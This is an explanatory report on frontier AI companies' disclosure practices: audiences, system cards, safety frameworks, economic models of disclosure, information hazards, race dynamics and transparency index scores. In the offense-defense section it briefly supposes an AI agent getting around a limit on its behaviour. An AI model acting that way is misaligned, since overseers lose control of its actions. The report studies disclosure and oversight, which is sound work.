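# What companies building high-stakes AI disclose, inside and outside the firm

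## The audiences and documents of AI disclosure

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers and define them by the computing power they use in training and sometimes by their revenue. Because these companies run the first tests on a new model, they usually know about its dangers before anyone else. Disclosure means sharing that knowledge, either internally with the company's staff, managers, safety teams or board, or externally with anyone outside the company.

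Information that is safe to share with one audience can be dangerous to share with another. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers who should receive each fact a company holds before it trains a large model. For example, he suggests telling the public only whether the company thinks its data centre security is good enough, since a full public account would also show attackers where to try. The home government would get the actual security level and the physical, personnel and technical measures behind it.

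### Who can use the information

Staff are the first audience, since they run the tests. They can fix a fault, delay a release or argue with their managers if the results reach them. The board can overrule the chief executive, but directors depend heavily on the information managers give them.

Business partners who host the model or build products on it need to know where it fails. Rivals told of a fault can look for it in their own models, but they can also use the information to catch up. Private exchanges between competitors may also raise problems under competition law. Belfield would limit such exchanges to what is necessary, or route them through a third party or a government.

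Assessors are outside bodies that test a company's models or examine its safety claims. An embedded assessor does this from inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Assessors can catch mistakes in the company's own testing, but they need time, and advance notice of when training will end lets them reserve staff for the work. The company may have a redaction right, which lets it remove information from an assessor's report before publication.

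Regulators and other government bodies can order changes where the law lets them. Cyber agencies, police, schools and job-retraining services can also prepare for a much stronger model before it arrives. Governments can also check whether a company's figures are consistent. Model performance follows fairly regular "scaling laws", so training time, computing power, amount of data and expected ability should roughly fit together. Belfield points out that a government has grounds for further questions if a company forecasts a modest model from an enormous training run. Rishi Bommasani, who co-led a Stanford project to score AI companies on transparency, says in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that without transparency, regulators "can't even pose the right questions".

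Investors can price a risk, press the directors about it, or sell. Affected third parties are people the model could harm even though they neither built nor bought it, such as the maintainers of a program it can break into. A general report does little for them because they need one specific fact, early enough to act on it.

The public includes customers, academics, journalists and voters. Customers need to know a model's limits and how to seek redress for harm, and academics need enough detail to study the model. Anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did. Published information also reaches every other audience at once, including people who mean harm, and the company can't take it back.

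### The main documents

A *system card* is a document a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. An early one accompanied OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It covered risks including bias, disinformation and cybersecurity, and described how OpenAI had brought in outside experts to try to make the model misbehave.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at given danger levels. It usually relies on capability thresholds. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before such a model is deployed, and requires them during development if the model crosses the next threshold, "Critical". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*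 (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Readers can check the commitments in a company's framework against the findings it reports in its system cards.

Neither document necessarily covers internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model before release or without any release. A company could use a model for its own coding and research for months without publishing a system card. An *internal-use risk report* describes the risks and safeguards of models deployed internally.

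An *incident report* describes something that went wrong and is usually written for a regulator. Some reporting schemes also cover near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. Speed matters more for this document than for the others because its recipients may still be able to limit the damage.

Companies also disclose plenty in other ways, such as board briefings, contract clauses, calls to officials and emails to software maintainers.

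### One test result, many possible recipients

Suppose a frontier developer's testers find that an unreleased model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. The company then has at least three pieces of information: that the model has this ability, how the testers got it to perform, and the list of flaws. Each is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Attackers could use the list to break into the software until the flaws are fixed. Knowing only that the model has this ability would help them much less, though it would suggest what to try with other models.

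Inside the company, the security team needs to know nearly everything because it has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Engineers who already use the model for daily work also need to know about the ability, or they may give the model access it should not have, but each additional person told is another possible source of a leak. The board needs less detail, but it needs to be asked clearly whether to hold the model back, restrict it or release it. Telling the board adds almost no risk of a leak, but it does create a record that the directors knew.

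The maintainers of the faulty software need the exact flaw and a way to reproduce it, and nobody else needs those details before the fix is released. Disclosure to maintainers mostly creates work, since someone has to confirm each finding and a volunteer project may receive more reports than it can handle. Partners could also run the model on their own code, but this gives a dangerous tool to more organisations and an advantage to those chosen. Rivals who hear of the model's ability can test their own models for it, but they also learn that it is achievable.

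Assessors could check the claim, but only with access to the model and some of the results, which would make them a security risk too. A government could defend its own systems and warn the operators of power grids and banks, but the company would lose some control over what happens next. Investors would want to know because a held-back product earns less, but news that reaches many investors will probably reach competitors too. The company could tell the public only that the ability exists and that updates are urgent. That might speed up repairs everywhere, but readers couldn't verify the claim without access to the model, so they would have reason to suspect it was advertising.

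In April 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model from general release and gave access to partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, so some were also rivals. The public got the general claim and, as Willison (2026) noted on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, a system card for a model most readers could not use. Quartz (2026) reported a commitment of up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme.

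Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. This is good evidence that telling partners first can uncover many flaws, but the count does not show how many had been repaired.

Sharing results with the government went less smoothly. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic and US agencies had tested the model together for vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner disclosed one result at a Senate hearing on June 11, saying the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The same month, the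 administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by disabling them for all customers. Anthropic said the government's security concern did not warrant the order. The case suggests that a company working closely with a government cannot count on deciding alone who learns of a result or who may use the model afterwards. It is only weak evidence that candour brings punishment, because the article does not report that the joint tests led to the order.

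### History: from open publication to voluntary promises

Machine learning began as an unusually open field. In 2001 most of the editorial board of its main journal resigned over subscription fees and closed access and joined JMLR, a free journal, according to JMLR's own history. In their resignation letter, quoted in a later open-access statement by researchers on an Oregon State University site, they asked for publication "at a cost that excludes no one". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) write in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that openness is usually defended because it spreads the benefits of research and lets researchers build on each other's work. It also had a side effect that matters more now. As *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes, open publication gave outsiders some view of the projects under way inside laboratories,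 which they would need to hold the laboratories to account.

The norm of openness was never absolute. Researchers often left out the code, data or trained model that someone would need to repeat the work. When they withheld results, it was usually to protect intellectual property, according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers with papers at two leading conferences. In it, 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model, and 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of harmful effects. Only 17% of those contacted answered any of the survey, so the figures are rough, but the gap between 84% and 22% is still large enough to take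 seriously.

The survey came during an argument over GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that OpenAI had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists concerns about fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. The company acknowledged that others could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk. It also quoted its 2018 charter, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing while making it more important to share safety research.

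Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility, and that some suspected a bid for media attention. In May OpenAI released a medium-sized version and gave the two largest to selected partners for research. It had released all four sizes by November, nine months after the first. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide any release decision into content, timing and distribution, and OpenAI had experimented with all three. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

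When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Critics could take this as proof that the model had been harmless, while supporters could credit the delay. Without a comparable model released all at once, readers can't tell from this episode which view is right.

Four years later, in March 2023, OpenAI reversed what it shared. It offered the public access to GPT-4 but withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power, the makeup of the training data and the training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report's long system card covers risks more than engineering, which fits the other half of the charter's prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said of the earlier openness that "we were wrong", and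 acknowledged that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition. Mollman (2023) collected these remarks in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* and adds a possible third motive, legal liability for copyrighted training data. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive led to a given omission from a report.

Governments then began asking companies for promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish a report on safety tests and important limitations for each significant public release that went beyond the current frontier. They also agreed to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities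 with each other and with governments, and to offer outsiders rewards or contests for finding weaknesses. The reporting commitment covered only public releases, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own use did not have to publish a report on it under this commitment.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, including Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out two levels of disclosure. The public gets an account of how the company carries out its commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Trusted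 actors, such as the home government, get more detail. The text does not assign anyone to check whether a company has applied the exceptions fairly.

Companies kept these promises unevenly. METR's December 2025 list includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. At the earlier Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Some of these disclosures became legal duties in 2025 and 2026, under laws including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

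## Arguments and economic models for and against disclosure

Promises and legal duties would matter less if companies already had good reasons to disclose. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under certain conditions a company will reveal everything it knows about its product, including the bad news, because its audience would assume something worse if it kept quiet. Economists call this *unravelling*. It requires that disclosure is free, that everyone knows the company holds the information, and that the audience can verify whatever the company discloses, perhaps through an auditor, so the company can stay silent but can't lie.

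### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose many AI companies have each scored their model's safety from 0 to 1, and every score is equally likely. Investors value each company at the score they expect it to have. If nobody publishes, investors assume the average, 0.5. A company with a score of 0.8 is then undervalued, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 0.5. Investors can then work out that the silent companies score between 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by publishing, which lowers the value investors place on the remaining silent companies to 0.125, and so on.

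Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that disclosure can't stop partway down the range of scores. Suppose investors value a silent company at some price P above zero. Every company scoring above P publishes, so the silent ones all score P or less. Their average is below P (here it is P/2), so investors are overpaying. The only price that lasts is zero, the worst possible score, and at that price no company gains by staying silent.

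If unravelling worked for frontier AI, a government could punish false statements and rely on the audience's suspicion of silence to make companies disclose the rest. But the argument works through price, so it covers only dangers whose losses the audience expects to bear. For example, a model might help someone attack a hospital that has no dealings with the company. If investors and customers don't expect to bear any of that loss, test results about the danger don't affect the price, so the company has no reason to publish them. Unravelling can also fail for dangers that do affect the price.

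### When disclosure has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the expense of having someone check a result or the business a company loses when rivals read the result.

Call the cost c and measure it in the same units as the score. A company with score x ends up with x − c if it publishes and with P, the value of silence, if it doesn't. At the cut-off score, T, the two are equal:

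T − c = P

The silent companies have scores between 0 and T. Their average score is T/2, so investors set P at T/2. The equation then becomes T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With a cost of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.2, and the bottom fifth of companies stay silent. A company scoring 0.15 would get 0.05 by publishing, but it gets 0.1 by staying silent with the rest of the bottom fifth. At a cost of 0.3, the bottom three-fifths stay silent, and at 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

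The companies also lose money as a group. Disclosure shifts value between companies but leaves the average at 0.5, while four-fifths of them pay 0.1 each, an average loss of 0.08 per company. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. An industry can therefore have a reason to resist disclosure rules even if none of its members is hiding anything terrible. Society may still benefit, since a fact that costs one company business may protect another company's customers.

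Test results also go out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies the cost argument to information that ages, and finds that people with fresh observations pay to certify them while people with stale ones stay silent. Companies update AI models often, so a company's silence might mean only that it last tested an older version, which would give customers little reassurance about the new one.

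*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a disclosure cost that varies between companies and that outsiders can't observe. This fits AI better than a fixed cost does, because publishing a finding about a dangerous ability might help attackers a lot or hardly at all, and the company usually knows more about this than its readers. When a company stays silent, readers can't tell whether it has a good reason for silence or a bad result. The paper also shows that disclosure can be costly without causing any silence, contrary to a common claim. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, a company with moderately bad news may accept the cost of publishing it so that investors don't assume the news is much worse.

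### When outsiders don't know whether the company has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. Since disclosing it wouldn't hurt the business, he argued that managers can withhold it because outsiders aren't sure they have it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the idea further, with investors unable to tell whether a manager's silence comes from ignorance or bad news.

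In a hypothetical group of 1,200 companies, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company has a 75% chance of having tested its model, so about 900 know their score and 300 don't. The 300 can't prove that they never ran the test. They say nothing, and their average score is 0.5.

Now suppose the tested companies stay silent if they score below some cut-off T. That adds 900T silent companies, with an average score of T/2. Altogether there are 300 + 900T silent companies, and their scores add up to 150 + 450T². Investors value each of them at the group's average. A tested company exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so that average has to equal T:

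150 + 450T² = T × (300 + 900T)

This simplifies to 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the only positive solution is T = 1/3. As a check, a third of the 900 tested companies, or 300, score below 1/3, and their average is 1/6. The 300 untested companies average 1/2, so the two groups together average 1/3.

Companies with low scores can stay silent if outsiders have even a little doubt about whether they tested. By the same calculation, if outsiders thought there was only a 5% chance that a company hadn't tested, tested companies that scored below about 0.18 would still stay silent.

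Companies can also choose whether to test, and a badly designed disclosure law could discourage them from testing. While publication is voluntary, a company that tests can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. A third of the time it withholds the score and its price is 1/3. Otherwise it publishes, and its price averages 2/3, for an overall average of 5/9. The price of an untested company is only 1/3. If a law requires tested companies to publish but doesn't require testing, only untested companies stay silent, and their price rises to 1/2. A company that tests also averages 1/2, so if the test costs anything, a company that cares only about its price will skip it.

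Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also worry that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Real companies also test to fix the problems they find, so the effect should be weaker than in the model. Even so, the calculation is a good argument for never imposing a duty to publish without a duty to test.

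### Audiences that can't or don't respond

Silence can also last when the audience has only a few possible responses, a case that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses. For example, a hospital might buy a model only if it expects a score of at least 0.4. If every company stays silent, the hospital expects a score of 0.5 and is willing to buy from any of them, including the two-fifths it would reject if it knew their scores. Even a company with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing, because the hospital would buy anyway. A regulator that can only allow or forbid a release has the same problem, but it can avoid it by refusing any model submitted without results.

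In practice, managers publish a lot of bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the older models with a fixed cost rule out. Smith suggests that some managers want a reputation for being forthcoming and others fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. The simple models are therefore better at explaining why silence can last than at predicting how much of it there will be.

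They also assume that the audience pays attention. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviewed research on disclosure laws and concluded that these often have little effect on readers but a significant effect on the people who have to disclose. One US rule, for example, requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals but doesn't ban exposure to them. It seems to influence employers' decisions more than workers', and to have more influence where a union can interpret the information. Similarly, a frontier developer might fix a fault to avoid having to describe it in a system card, even if few people would have read the card. This is one of the better arguments for publishing documents that few people read, provided that some of those readers are competent. Disclosure can also backfire, since an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer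 to act on it.

Customers could in principle pay for their own tests. But if one customer pays for a test and then declines to buy, the others learn the result for free. Each would rather wait for someone else to pay, so Loewenstein and colleagues expect a free market to supply too little of this information.

### Information hazards, trade secrets and lawsuits

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a capable group can work them out once it knows that something is possible. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public, because pointing to the most promising method saves an attacker from having to search for it.

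Removing the recipe from a system card deals only with the data hazard. If the card still reports that the model helps far more with viruses than with chemical weapons, an attacker gets a hint about where to start. Hiding information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A blacked-out paragraph in a safety report might have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

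Openness can also make people inside an organisation less candid. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. Members seemed to dissent less afterwards, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Engineers might hesitate to object to a release if they expected the press to report what they said. This is a reason to keep the minutes of release meetings private, but not the test results discussed in them.

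Bostrom warns that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and that insiders who owe their status to secrets tend to see danger in publishing them. He doesn't conclude that secrecy is usually right. A company may be correct when it calls a fact hazardous, but it shouldn't be the only judge of that.

Commercial reasons for silence have some merit. Smith's lecture notes explain that a company's willingness to disclose good news depends largely on whether the news is also good for its competitors. If a company has lowered its own costs, the news discourages rivals, so it's happy to publish. If it has learned that demand for a whole type of product is strong, the news attracts rivals, so it has reason to stay quiet. A report that a new training method produced a big jump in ability would probably attract rivals too. Companies do act on such fears, and frequently black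 out parts of the contracts they must file with US regulators.

Trade secrets mostly concern how a company built a model, whereas the public's interest is mostly in what the model can do and what has gone wrong with it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report could describe the hazardous use while leaving out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. If a company cites trade secrets to withhold the incident itself, it's more likely protecting its reputation.

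A candid report can also become evidence in court. If a company writes that its model could help with a certain crime, and someone later uses it to commit that crime, the victims can use the report to prove that the company knew of the risk. The company's lawyers will see this as a reason to write less, but victims need such proof, and people harmed by tobacco and chemical companies that concealed what they knew went without it for years. Kolt and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that limits or prevents the use of candid reporting against the reporter. Too broad a promise would leave victims with nobody to sue, so it matters whether the law protects only the report or also the conduct it describes.

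### Openness between competing developers

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness shrinks the leader's advantage in a race between developers, because everyone can use the same algorithms and code. Suppose that making a very advanced system controllable takes six more months of work once the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead could do it only by giving up first place, possibly to someone less careful. A developer with a small lead would face the same problem with a safety measure that made the system a hundred times slower.

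Bostrom makes this argument only against sharing code and scientific results. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't give away too much about other things, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He also sees a reason to bring in outsiders, because developers get plenty of feedback on whether a system is capable but much less on whether it is safe, and so can fool themselves more easily about safety. He finds openness about capabilities harder to judge because it helps society prepare but may also speed up the race.

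*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI mathematically. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so careful teams are slower. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

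Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly from the maximum, its chance of winning rises by half the size of the cut. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by the full size of the cut. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety and disaster never happens.

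If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take large risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and a third of races end in disaster.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between the teams matters. The leader cuts safety just enough that the other team would not gain by taking even more risk to overtake it. At e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

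The order changes when the rivals are less hostile and capability matters less. The table compares the two cases, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and µ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The model's safest case requires developers who don't know their own capabilities, so it doesn't describe companies that test their AI systems. This makes the model's surprising and often-cited result, that information increases danger, less relevant to real companies. For them, the useful comparison is between the last two rows, where publishing capabilities increases danger in one column and reduces it in the other. Nobody has measured e or µ for the AI industry, so the model can't be used to tell which column is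 closer to the truth.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out most of what disclosure is supposed to achieve. It has no regulator, and its teams can't make an agreement or check each other's precautions. A company might ease a race by publishing credible evidence of its precautions, but it might intensify the race if it publishes only how capable its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams would need for an agreement.

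### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe consider only misuse. They ask when publishing research helps attackers more than it helps the people trying to stop them.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have found the knowledge anyway or who can't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the company publishes. Code helps those who couldn't write it themselves, and a trained model's weights help those who couldn't afford the training. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, a fix exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

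Disclosing software flaws usually does well on these tests because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Disclosure does less well in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

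Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the software. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Software that detects fake speech might help, but it would have to run on ordinary calls, which would mean surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

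Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that withholding research is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. After OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, two students at Brown University released their own version to show that withholding was futile. If every researcher reasons that way, nobody will withhold anything. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

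Their conclusion is about research, and it doesn't fully apply to reports about risk. If a company discloses that one of its AI agents got around a limit on its behaviour, other companies running similar agents can check their own systems, while an attacker learns little unless the report explains how to make it happen again. The security case for silence is therefore much weaker for such a report than for weights, code or step-by-step methods. The favourable view of disclosing software flaws, though, depends on maintainers fixing them as fast as they are reported. Claude Mythos Preview found so many flaws that many could still be unfixed if they were published after a few weeks.

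### Who should receive how much detail

Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the benefits of openness that are unrelated to security, including civilian control of science. For many people, those benefits are the main reason for openness. Someone who has to live with a risk has a claim to know about it even if telling them doesn't reduce it. They may want to avoid it, insure against it, or vote for someone who promises to stop it. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thinks people are justified in fearing a concentration of the power to create human-level AI and choose its values.

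Bostrom describes an argument between technocrats and democrats. The technocrats point to Europe's fight over genetically modified crops and say that wide public debate produces more anger than understanding. The democrats reply that programmers, chief executives and government insiders may serve their own interests, and that the decision is too important to leave to them. The two sides disagree about both facts and rights. Even if evidence from the crop debate showed that the public makes poor decisions about technology, it wouldn't show that the public has no right to make them.

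The most developed compromise is to match the detail to the audience. Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive full descriptions of training runs, including the data, computing power and methods. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would see other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Some reports could be shared with rivals anonymously, though rivals might guess the company from the kind of test. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith.

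This answers much of the case against openness, because attackers and rivals don't get the training methods and the people best placed to fix a problem still hear of it. Kolt and colleagues admit that some information is hard to sort. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also improves the product, so a company could argue for keeping it from its rivals.

The scheme also needs a government that can keep secrets, understand the reports it receives and act on them impartially. Kolt and colleagues say governments will have to develop all three abilities. If Senator Warner's account of the Mythos Preview tests is right, a central store of reports on dangerous capabilities would be a tempting and poorly protected target.

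The recipients don't include the general public, though governments would get copies of what companies already publish. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of the co-authors worked there. People at a company the scheme would cover therefore helped decide who should be told, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Private reporting to the government also weakens the pressure on a company to publish, because it adds another innocent explanation for public silence. In Dye's model, outsiders already can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or simply hasn't tested. With private reporting, the company may also have told the government everything. The public can't check how the government handles the reports, either. An agency might ignore a serious warning, or want the dangerous ability for its own use, and voters would have no way to find out. Independent experts would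 see some of the reports, but they would have to keep them secure.

A company could reduce the problem by publishing the date, recipient and general subject of each private report, along with its reasons for withholding the rest. An assessor who had read both versions could confirm that the public summary was fair. None of this would help an attacker much. Readers still couldn't check the findings themselves, and would have to trust the assessor instead of the company.

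## Scores of what companies publish

Several groups have scored or graded many companies on which subjects they have published anything about. Outsiders can check this, though they can rarely check a company's safety findings. The most detailed of these assessments is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

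### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. Of these, 34 cover what went into a model, including training data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The last 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

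The team scores each company on one flagship model. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, by searching public documents. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated the search, and staff reviewed everything it found. On average, the agent found information that staff had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. Ordinary customers are unlikely to find published information that specialists overlook.

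Two team members then scored every indicator separately. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores and settled those by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and had a week to make a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. This stage raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average, so a company may have scored low partly because it didn't contest its draft scores.

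The "AI bug bounty" indicator covers whether a company runs a public programme that rewards outsiders for finding faults, and whether that programme includes the flagship model. OpenAI answered in its own report, while the Stanford team assembled Anthropic's entry. Two scorers judged each entry, and both companies could contest the result. OpenAI got the point because it had published extensive details of its bounty. Anthropic also has a bounty but scored zero because it had left out key terms. The indicator is one of seven on monitoring after release, where OpenAI scored five and Anthropic four, and it accounts for the whole gap.

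### Results from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 | The team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 57.9 | 85 | 33 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 (often given as 40) | 95 | 14 | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because researchers asked companies for information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Two smaller developers, AI21 Labs and Writer, disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from training their models. The index can therefore increase disclosure as well as measure it, at least when companies cooperate.

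According to the project website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The team scored some of the companies that declined, but not Microsoft, Nvidia or Apple. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Contrary to the unravelling argument, staying silent may have been safer, since a company with no score probably attracts less attention than one with the lowest score.

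IBM scored highest in 2025 with 95 points, the most in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known frontier developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

IBM disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. IBM also took the exercise seriously, following the format of the team's sample answers in nearly all of its own. Stanford has industry partnerships with IBM and Google, but Wan and colleagues say these didn't affect the scores.

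The top three all sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do so averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. This is roughly what the unravelling argument predicts, since business customers take on some of a model's risks and can use what companies disclose when choosing a supplier. But four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

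### What companies disclose least

Companies earned 15% of the available points for basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power, and 29% for indicators on who uses the models and what effects they have. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in training. The developers whose models used the most computing power, by outside estimates, disclosed the least about it.

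Twelve companies published tests of their model's abilities at release, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of their model's risks. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its ability tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers.

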